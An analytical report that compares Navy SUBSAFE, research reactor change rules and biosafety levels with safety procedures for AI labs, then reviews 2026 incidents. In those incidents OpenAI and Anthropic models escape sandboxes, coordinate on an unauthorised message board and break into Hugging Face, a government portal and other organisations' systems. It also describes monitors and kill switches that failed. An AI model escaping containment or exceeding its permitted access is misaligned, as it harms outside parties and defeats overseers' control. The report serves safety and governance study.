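The Navy designed SUBSAFE by working backward from one accident, the loss of the submarine Thresher during a deep dive in April 1963. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), delivered to Congress, describes what the Navy thinks happened. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew couldn't reach the equipment they needed to stop the water. Spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. When the crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks, ice blocked the air pipes, and Thresher became too heavy to rise.

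Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last maintenance period, shipyard inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests wouldn't delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 may have been.

Within two months of the sinking, the Navy set up SUBSAFE. The program covers every structure, system and component critical to keeping water out or recovering from flooding. The Navy marks this boundary on diagrams in what it calls boundary books, so a worker can look up whether a particular valve is inside it. Sullivan stressed that SUBSAFE covers nothing else. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE doesn't address whether the submarine can carry out its mission.

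Inside the boundary, the rules are strict. Suppose a yard needs to replace a valve that holds back seawater. Under a process called re-entry control, someone first writes down the work and the standards it must meet. The yard uses material that it has tracked since purchase. The people who authorize, do, test and certify the job all sign their names. Without these records the Navy won't certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". After a major overhaul, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office present. Any of them can stop the process until a problem is resolved. The submarine then goes through sea trials and another review before it can operate without restrictions.

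From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In the 40 years between Thresher's loss and Sullivan's testimony, it lost only Scorpion. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. SUBSAFE isn't the only reason for the drop, since submarines improved in other ways too. Scorpion wasn't SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the program wouldn't have addressed. A program with such a narrow scope leaves some hazards out, and the Navy accepts this because it has other programs for other hazards.

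The Navy also changed the original certification criterion 37 times in 11 years. It later redrew the boundary as submarines became better at recovering from flooding and the Navy got better at tracking materials. A steering group of admirals and senior civilians defines the program's scope, so a worried manager can't add to it alone.

### Research reactors and their envelopes

A submarine's valves stay in the same place, so the Navy can show its boundary on a diagram. A diagram wouldn't work for a research reactor, where staff keep trying new things with the same machine. Instead, reviewers approve a set of limits once, called a pre-approved envelope, and staff may work within it without new approval.

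A reactor's license sets the outermost limits. One NRC license caps steady power at 20 megawatts and makes a separate set of technical specifications binding. Technical specifications can also give the reasons for their limits, as the NRC's *Technical Specifications for the GEH Nuclear Test Reactor* does.

For changes and new experiments, staff follow 10 CFR 50.59, the federal regulation titled *Changes, tests, and experiments*. They start from the safety analysis report, which describes the facility and the accidents that engineers have analyzed. If a proposed experiment goes beyond that description, the staff check whether it would require a change to the technical specifications. If it would, they need a license amendment from the NRC. Otherwise, they apply eight tests.

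In four of the tests, the staff check whether the experiment would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident the report already covers, or of a malfunction of important equipment. In two more, they check whether it could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. In the last two, they check whether it would breach or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and whether they are departing from the method of analysis behind the safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting). If any answer is yes, they must get the amendment before they begin.

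Suppose a university wants to irradiate a new kind of sample in its reactor. If the sample behaves like those already covered in the reactor's safety analysis report, the university can go ahead once its own reactor committee is satisfied. If the sample could burst and damage the fuel in a way nobody has analyzed, the university has to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a license amendment. When staff decide they don't need an amendment, they write down why, keep the record for five years, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

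The reactor's own staff therefore do most of the sorting, and the regulator checks it later. The NRC's *Non-Power Facilities* lists separate inspection procedures for experiments, design changes and fuel movement. In April 2026, inspectors found that staff at Purdue University's reactor had performed an experiment using a procedure that the reactor committee hadn't approved, according to the inspection list published by TRTR, an association of research reactors. They recorded a violation at the lowest of the NRC's four severity levels. One case can't establish how often such mistakes happen, but this one happened in a field with decades of practice and far fewer experiments than an AI lab.

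The envelope also protects research from slow rule-making. In April 2008, the commission told its staff to make license renewal for research reactors more efficient. The final rule, the NRC's *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024), came more than 16 years later. The current 50.59 tests date from 1999, but the NRC took until 2022 to publish its guide to using them at these facilities, *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2022). Reactor staff could keep running new experiments throughout. An AI lab would have to revise its limits much faster, probably with every new model.

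### Biosafety levels

Biology laboratories match their precautions to the microbe and the task. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe four biosafety levels in a joint manual. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 2 is for microbes such as salmonella, which can make people ill but don't usually spread through the air in a laboratory. Level 3, for microbes such as the one that causes tuberculosis, adds controls on entry and airflow. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff work in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply.

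The same microbe can require different biosafety levels for different tasks. During the COVID pandemic, CDC guidance allowed laboratories to run routine diagnostic tests at level 2 but called for level 3 when they grew the virus, because growing it produces far more of it. A technician working at the right level doesn't need permission for each test tube, because the room, the equipment and her training already limit the harm a spill can do.

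This arrangement is weakest when something moves from a higher level to a lower one. In June 2014, staff in a high-containment laboratory at the CDC treated anthrax samples to kill the bacteria and sent them to laboratories with fewer precautions, but the treatment hadn't reliably worked. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, though none fell ill. Staff in the receiving laboratories could follow all their own rules and still be in danger, because someone else had misclassified the samples. An AI lab takes a similar step when it decides that a model is safe enough to leave a sealed test environment.

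### Criteria for an AI lab

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that nuclear precedents can provide useful concepts and warnings even though the technologies differ greatly, but that copying a policy directly requires a closer resemblance. An AI lab can likewise borrow these ways of drawing a boundary around high-consequence operations, but it has to work out for itself which operations to include.

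SUBSAFE's designers began with the harm they most wanted to prevent. An AI lab can identify these harms by asking whether they are irreversible and whether they reach people outside the lab. Deleting a dataset that has a backup doesn't belong on the list of operations that need formal procedures, because a researcher can restore it. A large pretraining run may deserve a review to protect the budget, but it doesn't belong on the list for that reason alone, because only the lab suffers if the run fails. Moving model weights does belong, because a thief could use a stolen copy against other people.

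The lab also has to decide how serious the possible harm must be for an operation to require formality. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe risks to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That would be much too high a threshold for this purpose. A model that broke into a hospital's computers and copied its patient records might fall below both thresholds, yet the hospital couldn't undo the breach.

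Irreversibility and outside reach describe what could go wrong, but a person launching a run needs to know beforehand whether that run could cause such harm. The biosafety approach is more useful for this, if we treat the model's capability as roughly like the microbe and the access it receives as roughly like the task. The runs to worry about combine high capability with broad access. A small model that can barely write a working program won't do much with an internet connection, and a very capable model in a sealed sandbox has few ways to affect anyone outside.

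Access has to include people's access to the model as well as the model's access to the world. Weights on a hard drive don't do anything, but someone who steals them can run the model without any of the lab's controls.

A capability test may miss abilities that better tools would reveal. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Another lab could apply the same caution to its list of high-consequence operations by treating every model from its newest generation as highly capable until testing is complete. This would bring some harmless work under the rules for a few weeks.

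Access is easier to control because software can enforce the limits. OpenAI lists sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections "by default" among its security measures. The restrictions apply unless a researcher asks to loosen them, so the lab only has to review those requests.

### Which operations would go on the list?

Applied to a lab's work, the criteria pick out a small number of steps. The table sets out one possible version.

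| Operation | What could go badly wrong | What would need approval | What would stay free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a frontier RL run | The model finds a way out of the sandbox and acts on someone else's computers | The model, its tools and connections, and who is on duty | Changing settings, tasks and scoring within those limits |
| Connecting a model to live systems | It alters records or reads passwords | Each new system or wider permission | Using a connection that already has approval |
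| Moving model weights | A copy reaches the wrong person or an insecure site | The destination and the recipient, with a second person checking both | Working with the weights where they are |
| Testing with safeguards off | A model that no longer refuses harmful requests reaches a real target | The targets, the isolation and the person watching | Repeating tests in the same arrangement |
| Starting internal deployment | Many employees give a new model work, and faults spread into many systems | The first group of users, the permissions and any later expansion | Everyday use within those permissions |

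Most of a lab's work would stay off the list. Researchers could train small models, compare mixtures of training text, write code and analyze results without asking for approval. They could also run experiments with more capable models in a sealed sandbox. The delays in the earlier formula would then affect little of the critical path.

Some of these controls already exist in general terms. OpenAI's framework lists approval by several people as one way the company protects unreleased weights, and it provides for approving models for internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable. Unlike a Navy-style procedure, it doesn't specify who signs for a particular transfer or what they must check first.

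The RL run is the hardest case because the work keeps changing after it starts. If the lab approved one exact plan, a researcher who wanted to change the scoring in the third week would have to get the plan approved again. If the lab instead approved an envelope of allowed changes, she could change the scoring as long as the model got no new tools, connections or permissions, but she would need a new approval to give it a web browser.

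A lab could adapt several of the 50.59 criteria for this purpose. Before making a change, the researcher could ask whether it would make a known kind of failure noticeably more likely or more harmful, or remove a barrier that the original approval depended on. She should also ask whether anyone has replaced the safety tests that the approval relied on. Otherwise a team under pressure could swap a test the model fails for one it passes.

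The test about new types of accident would be hard to apply to AI research. Reactor engineers can often calculate what a sample will do to the fuel, but an AI researcher can't calculate what a new scoring rule will teach a model, so she often doesn't know whether a change could cause a new kind of failure. If the lab treats "don't know" as a yes, nearly every change needs approval and the envelope is useless. If it treats it as a no, the test has no effect. The lab would do better to base approvals on what the model can reach, and to handle surprising behavior by watching the run and letting anyone on duty stop it.

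It would also have to retest the model during a long training run, because the model may gain abilities it lacked at the start. According to OpenAI's framework, further training can change a model's capabilities enough to undermine an earlier risk assessment. A launch approval could therefore expire at a set checkpoint, or when a routine test shows a large jump in capabilities.

Even within the list, some steps need less formality than others. The procedures of NETL, a teaching laboratory with a research reactor, call for a briefing before complex or infrequently performed work. An engineer who moves weights between the same two secure sites every week may need only a second person to check the destination. A team starting a large RL run for the first time in four months should probably meet first to discuss how they would stop it.

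### Rickover's objection

Rickover would have distrusted a plan to confine formality to a few high-consequence operations. In his 1979 testimony, he recalled an admiral whose conventionally powered ships had serious engineering problems. The admiral asked for a copy of one procedure that Rickover used to identify faulty equipment, thinking it would fix the problems, but it didn't. Rickover said that any successful program works as "an integrated whole of many factors", and that nobody can pick out one of them as the key. He warned that "one or two simple procedures" wouldn't make reactors safe.

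The admiral's plan failed because a form for reporting faulty pumps is only useful if the sailor who fills it in can recognize a faulty pump, somebody is required to fix it, and an inspector will notice when nobody does. A launch checklist at an AI lab depends on the same conditions. The person using it must understand the run well enough to spot a wrong answer and be free to delay the launch.

Rickover treated the machinery and the crew as parts of one system. He wanted reactors that could withstand expected disturbances without immediate action from the operator, and he had engineers design for the worst credible conditions instead of average ones. People often pressed him to reduce the radiation shielding to make new ships smaller and lighter. He replied that removing 100 tons of it would make a typical submarine only 2 percent lighter but expose the crew to ten times as much radiation.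 For an AI lab, this means a careful launch procedure can't make up for an insecure sandbox.

However, the admiral took one practice and hoped it would fix everything. The Navy's SUBSAFE program does almost the opposite, applying a full set of practices to a limited part of the ship. It relies on trained people, written requirements, controlled materials, signed records and independent audits. An AI lab could do the same for its five operations, and Rickover's anecdote would then count much less against it. Rickover also wrote, in the article that Yang reprints, that paying attention to detail "does not mean that you should do everything", although he was advising managers about their time.

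SUBSAFE is an imperfect counterexample, because the Navy around it is also formal. Sullivan credits uniform training and military discipline as well as the program's own rules. Every year, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and are reminded that people were dying as it happened. Even so, a review in the mid-1980s found that after years of success, people had become complacent and begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. A researcher who improvises for three months and then launches one large run has much less practice at working formally than a shipyard welder does.

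The best answer may be a small group of trained launch staff who handle the listed operations for every research team. They would get regular practice, and researchers could work informally the rest of the time. But each side may assume the other understands the run, as the designers and production managers did in Burns and Stalker's study. A lab could reduce that risk by having the researcher explain the run to the launch staff and stay until it has started safely, with one named person responsible throughout. This costs more than a checklist. Rickover's objection is convincing against a lab that adopts only the checklist, but much less so against one that also pays for the staff and checks needed to make it work.

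### When nobody recognizes the hazard

Confining formality to a short list of operations works only if people notice when an operation belongs on the list. Suppose a lab launches 1,000 runs a week, of which 1 percent, or ten, are hazardous. One person screens every run beforehand and sends the worrying ones for review. If she misses 5 percent of the hazardous runs, one goes ahead without review every two weeks on average, or 26 a year.

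She will also send some harmless runs for review. If she sends 5 percent of the 990, the reviewers will get about 50 false alarms a week. The hazardous runs she catches bring the total to 59 requests, of which five out of six are harmless. At half a day each, these requests would fully occupy about six reviewers, leaving none of the spare time that prevents long queues. The reviewers would also learn to expect most requests to be harmless.

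If she were more cautious, she would miss fewer hazardous runs but order more needless reviews. Suppose she could cut her misses to 2 percent of hazardous runs by flagging 15 percent of harmless ones. About ten hazardous runs a year would still get through, and needless reviews would triple to almost 150 a week.

She makes so many errors because she is trying to predict what an experiment will do, which is often what the experiment is meant to find out. The lab could sort runs by capability and access instead. Launch software can check which model a run uses and what the lab has allowed it to reach. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 runs combine a highly capable model with a route out of the sandbox, and all ten hazardous runs are among them. This is plausible if "hazardous" means able to harm people outside, since a run needs a way to reach them. The lab reviews all 40, so it does 30 needless reviews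 a week instead of 50. If the access records are right, no hazardous run escapes review.

Access records won't always be right. If 1 percent of the year's 520 hazardous runs have a route out that nobody recorded, about five get through. At 5 percent, the number is back to 26. Sorting by access is an improvement only if the lab can track access more accurately than people can judge experiments. That seems likely, since engineers can test for a network connection.

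The lab could also review shared environments instead of individual runs. Suppose the 40 runs use eight standing environments, each with fixed tools and connections. If each environment needs a new approval every four weeks because the model or its access has changed, reviewers would make two decisions a week.

| How the lab sorts its runs | Reviews per week | Hazardous runs per year that escape the rules |
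|---|---:|---|
| A person judges each experiment | 59 | 26 |
| Every run with a capable model and outside access gets a review | 40 | 0 with perfect access records; 5 if they miss 1% of hazardous runs; 26 if they miss 5% |
| Reviewers approve each shared environment | 2 | The same as for access-based review of each run |

With two decisions a week, reviewers could spend three days on each and still do about a fifth of the work that 59 half-day reviews require. If AI agents quadrupled the number of runs, having a person judge each experiment would generate 236 reviews a week and miss 104 hazardous runs a year, but the number of environments might hardly change. However, nobody would examine the hazardous runs individually, so reviewers would have to approve limits that hold even if a run goes very badly, much like Rickover's rule of designing for the worst credible conditions.

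Sorting by access lets one mistake affect many runs, a weakness that doesn't show up in the averages. When people judge experiments one at a time, each mistake mostly affects one run, but a hole in a shared sandbox affects every run that uses it. If 300 of the sealed runs use highly capable models and the hole stays open for a week, all 300 have a way out that nobody has reviewed. If the lab underrates a model, it puts every run with that model in the wrong category. But engineers can attack one sandbox repeatedly to find holes and monitor its outgoing traffic with a separate system, and they can't do anything comparable for 1,000 separate judgments.

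People can also carry a hazard out of a sealed sandbox. One example in the loss-of-control tiers of OpenAI's framework is a model that can put subtle flaws or hidden vulnerabilities into software without expert reviewers finding them. If staff copy code written by such a model out of the sandbox and run it on the lab's main systems, the model has affected those systems without a network connection. The lab would have to treat using a model's code as a form of access, and an approval for internal deployment should cover where that code may run as well as who may interact with the model.

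## Would a short list of formal operations have covered the incidents of 2026?

During 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly did things on other people's computers without being asked. In five cases, the companies and the press have described what staff were working on at the time. To cover those cases, a lab that applied strict rules only to a short list of operations would have had to include this work on the list, and most of it looked ordinary.

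### Hacking tests

The most serious case was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was doing what its technical report calls "routine testing" of the hacking skills of several models, including one it had built only for internal research. Staff had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do without them, and relied on a sandbox to keep the models off the internet. The models escaped the sandbox and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's.

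Staff had several warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and that agents were reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. Responders fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

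OpenAI took eight days to notice that its own models were involved in a break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems started an investigation, and a day later staff connected the models to the break-in.

The main human error seems to have been poor communication. The leaders handling the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or what it meant, although a team had seen signs of it in May and responders had found it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

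The test also made trouble more likely. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A reviewer could have asked beforehand what a model would do when it got stuck, but OpenAI wanted hard tasks to measure the limits of the models' abilities.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The models were supposed to attack invented companies in a simulation, and Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. But Anthropic had misunderstood its arrangement with Irregular, an outside firm that provided the test environment,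 and the machines were online. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malware that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic had been running hacking tests since February 2025, and it acknowledges that simulations with only invented targets can appear low-risk. The earliest break-ins happened in April. Staff found all three cases on July 24, a day after they began looking, so at least one had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed either.

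Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and one model kept attacking in all four of its runs after recognizing that its target was real. Still, the mistake that exposed real organizations was an ordinary one that formal communication is meant to prevent. Repeating an instruction back may not help, though, if two companies use the same words to mean different things. Trying to open a website from the test machine would have been safer.

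### Tasks that looked harmless

Two other cases involved much less alarming work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, staff asked it to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, a task from a public competition. They told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. But the competition's instructions were to publish results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then published its results on GitHub.

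OpenAI wasn't treating the model as routine, since it had limited and monitored the model's internal use. But the evaluation was an ordinary research task, and the company's existing safety tests hadn't revealed this kind of behavior. Staff closed the post "quickly", though OpenAI doesn't give a time. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI couldn't undo it because other entrants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it.

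The second case happened early on June 19, Australian time. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government gave to parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* describes the work as training in one place and as an evaluation in another. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

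OpenAI recorded the break-in by August 12, about eight weeks after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A request to look up public spending is unlikely to have stood out among so many. The company took another four weeks to email the Australian agency responsible, at an address meant for tips from the public. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Both complaints are about what happened after the break-in, and there is no clear report of a mistake in how staff set up the task.

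### A run that already had a safety case

On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only stored copies of web pages, but it reached a live public chatbot. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is one of the more demanding kinds of formal review, so OpenAI wasn't treating this run as routine.

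Detection was much faster than in the earlier cases. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitoring flagged the event after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed.

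OpenAI then found similar cases that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. In some of them, the agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, and OpenAI's review process had treated this as a sign that the agent hadn't got out, though an agent can get out without obtaining anything.

OpenAI had tightened its security after the July attack, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades were not enough. According to Business Standard, OpenAI had kept some outside connections for tasks such as logging and authentication. When OpenAI had AI agents attack those services, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one.

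### Three ways to write the list

A lab could base its list on the size of a training run, the capability of the model, or the model's access to outside systems. The table shows whether each kind of list would have included the work involved in the incidents.

| Incident | Large training runs | Highly capable models | Access to outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public post by a long-running model | No, it was an evaluation | Yes, OpenAI had already restricted the model's use | Doubtful, because the sandbox was supposed to block public sites |
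| Australian health portal, June | Unclear, because reports mention both training and evaluation | Unclear, because the model's capability isn't public | Yes, the agent was using live government websites |
| Hugging Face attack, July | No for the hacking test, perhaps for earlier training | Yes | Only if the list counted indirect connections |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, found in July | No | Yes for the newest models, perhaps not for the oldest | Only if someone had tested the connection |
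| Training run of September 20 | Perhaps, depending on its size | Yes | Only if someone had found the gap |

A list limited to large training runs does worst, because it would have missed at least three of the five incidents. It might have helped indirectly with the Hugging Face attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the agents' behavior had emerged more than two months earlier. In one training run in May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and it tried to get them through a shared internal service. A reviewer might have caught one such impossible task, but OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task works as intended.

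A list based on capability would probably have included at least three of the incidents, but its threshold would be hard to set. In Anthropic's tests, the oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, did the most serious damage, and none of the break-ins needed sophisticated hacking because the models exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. If a lab set its threshold at the ability to discover new security flaws, it could exempt a model capable of breaking into a badly protected company. Lowering the threshold to include such models would also bring in a great deal of harmless research.

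Access looks like the best criterion in principle, but in four of the five cases, the lab thought it had blocked the route the model used. A list based on the lab's own records might have included only the Australian case.

Access records may still be right most of the time. Suppose a lab's records are right for 99 percent of its hazardous runs, and reviewers make all of those runs safe. Every accident will then come from the other 1 percent, so anyone who studies only the accidents will find that the records were wrong every time. The incidents do show that a lab should base its list on tested connections rather than intended ones, and should count any service that can pass a model's requests to the internet.

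The list of five operations proposed earlier does better than any of these single criteria. It includes frontier RL runs, internal deployment, and testing with safeguards off, which covers the hacking tests at both companies. But anyone drawing up such a list after these incidents would naturally include those operations, so this isn't a fair test. The incidents also don't show how much harmless work each list would have brought under review, because the labs have published their accidents but not a full count of the operations that went well.

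### Would the checks have worked?

The case for a formal check is clearest for Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem. Staff would have needed to do this once for each test environment, not for each of the 141,006 runs. Watching a small trial would have been much less reliable. Only about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including one.

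In the Hugging Face case, the restart on July 7 was the decision that most needed a formal check, but it isn't on the list of five operations. Naval practice would have required a named person to give permission after learning what had gone wrong. That person could have insisted on hearing from everyone who had investigated the earlier alerts, and might then have learned about the message board. But the on-call staff already knew about it on June 27 and still didn't think the test had to stop. Requiring permission would have helped only if the person giving it had understood the danger better than the on-call staff did.

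Prior approval would probably have done little in the Australian case, because a request to let an agent research public medical spending on government websites sounds harmless, and a busy reviewer would probably have approved it. In the case of the model that posted publicly, a careful reviewer might have noticed that the competition's instructions contradicted the company's. Catching such conflicts would require reading the instructions for every outside task, which is realistic for a few evaluations a week but not for thousands.

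The September incident is the clearest example of a formal review failing. OpenAI had written down the assumption that mattered, but it was false. Someone at the company was examining the problem within 18 minutes, yet OpenAI still couldn't stop the run promptly. At Hugging Face, the agents had gone from controlling one small part of the system to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. At that speed, a delay of two and a half hours matters, and a stop mechanism that staff test regularly may prevent more harm than another approval before launch.

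OpenAI claims that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the monitoring caught the September incident quickly. But the company had used what it learned from the July attack to improve its detection of that sort of behavior, so replaying that attack is an easier test than a new kind of failure would be.

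### Incidents that the labs didn't report

Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the companies, which can choose what to disclose. Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI has since notified dozens of outside organizations about unwanted actions by its agents, according to Mediafax, and expects its review to take months.

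OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026). That period excludes the signs that staff saw in May and the June 27 advice to let the test continue, which matter most for judging OpenAI's operating practices.

With so few cases, a few more disclosures could change which list looks best. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes several summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents searched federal websites. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. These cases resemble the Australian one, so they favor a list based on access. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan,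 2026) mentions another incident, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. That incident supports including tests run by outsiders.

All five incidents in the table come from two companies, but that doesn't show that their competitors operate more carefully. Anthropic went months without knowing about three break-ins, then found them within a day of starting to look. A lab that hasn't searched its records could have had similar incidents and have nothing to report.

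## How much time have the AI labs' own formal steps cost?

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced several steps similar to those used on submarines, including written approvals and a time limit for dealing with alarms. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed parts of their training, and both have published some figures on the delays. But most of the lost time went into repairing weak systems or slowing down on purpose, so adding up the pauses would overstate how much time careful work takes on an ordinary day.

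### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, sets out a rule for handling alarms. Software watches all RL training and evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. When the software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

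If the software had rated the alert serious enough, the rule would have required the responders who let the hacking test continue on June 27 to stop it unless they could show that the alert was false.

OpenAI applies its strictest rules to its most dangerous models, which the Department of Energy would call a graded approach. Its requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", says Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was about to release, might be able to break into well-defended systems on its own. It then extended its monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's chief of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), adds that staff had to evaluate Astra's alignment (whether it behaves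 as intended) before deploying it more widely inside the company.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* came out on September 28, eight days after an agent in a training run reached a live chatbot. It proposes that a lab should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make these documents as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal deployment or release.

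*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 at the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the proposed review. After a team writes its safety case, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and both count in that leader's performance review.

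The individual veto resembles the one each examiner held on the Navy's oral boards. Making one leader answerable for the run is also close to what Rickover wanted. However, that research leader may also be one of the run's reviewers, which would make that part of the review less independent.

Some of this was still only a plan in the autumn. In late September, both 卜 and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported that OpenAI was putting the recommendations into practice, not that they were already in force. Safety cases were put into practice faster. By November, when OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs, researchers had to link every job that ran agents to an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal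 deployment, and another before release.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Pause the activity if staff can't dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes | In force since August |
| Evaluate Astra's alignment before wider internal deployment | In force by September |
| Link every research job that runs agents to an approved safety case | In force by November |
| Review safety before a model moves to the next stage | In force by November |
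| Let each senior reviewer veto a frontier RL run | Guideline; OpenAI was introducing it in late September |
| Pause a run automatically if an urgent alert goes unanswered | Guideline; OpenAI was introducing it in late September |
| Have a colleague write a dissent report | Guideline; OpenAI was introducing it in late September |

When three reviewers can each veto a run, the delay depends on how the lab organizes the review. Suppose each reviewer is equally likely to take one, two, three, four or five days. If all three read the safety case at once, the review lasts as long as the slowest reviewer takes, which is 4.2 days on average. If they read it one after another, the average is nine days. For a 60-day run, that is a delay of 7 or 15 percent, or less if engineers are still preparing the run during the review.

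For smaller jobs, the delay depends more on how many can share a safety case. The rule Raj describes doesn't require a new case for every job. If a team can run 100 experiments under one approved case, a researcher waits only when she wants to run something it doesn't cover. If OpenAI reads the rule more strictly, she will have to wait for approval more often.

### A stop outside the researchers' code

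When a researcher starts a job, her code requests an ID from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, the inference engine (the shared software that runs the model) checks with Control Room that the ID is still valid. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring program cancels the ID in Control Room, and within 35 seconds the engine stops accepting the job's requests. The job's own code may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out.

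OpenAI put the stop in the shared engines because researchers write many separate programs and keep editing them. If each program had its own stop, someone could accidentally delete it or copy an old version without one, and nobody would find out until they needed it. All these programs get their output through a few engines that change much less, so OpenAI can install and test the stop there.

This partly answers the objection that nobody can write procedures for research that changes every day. A lab can apply strict rules to the parts that stay the same, such as the engines, the network and the storage for model weights, and still let researchers change their experiments as often as they like.

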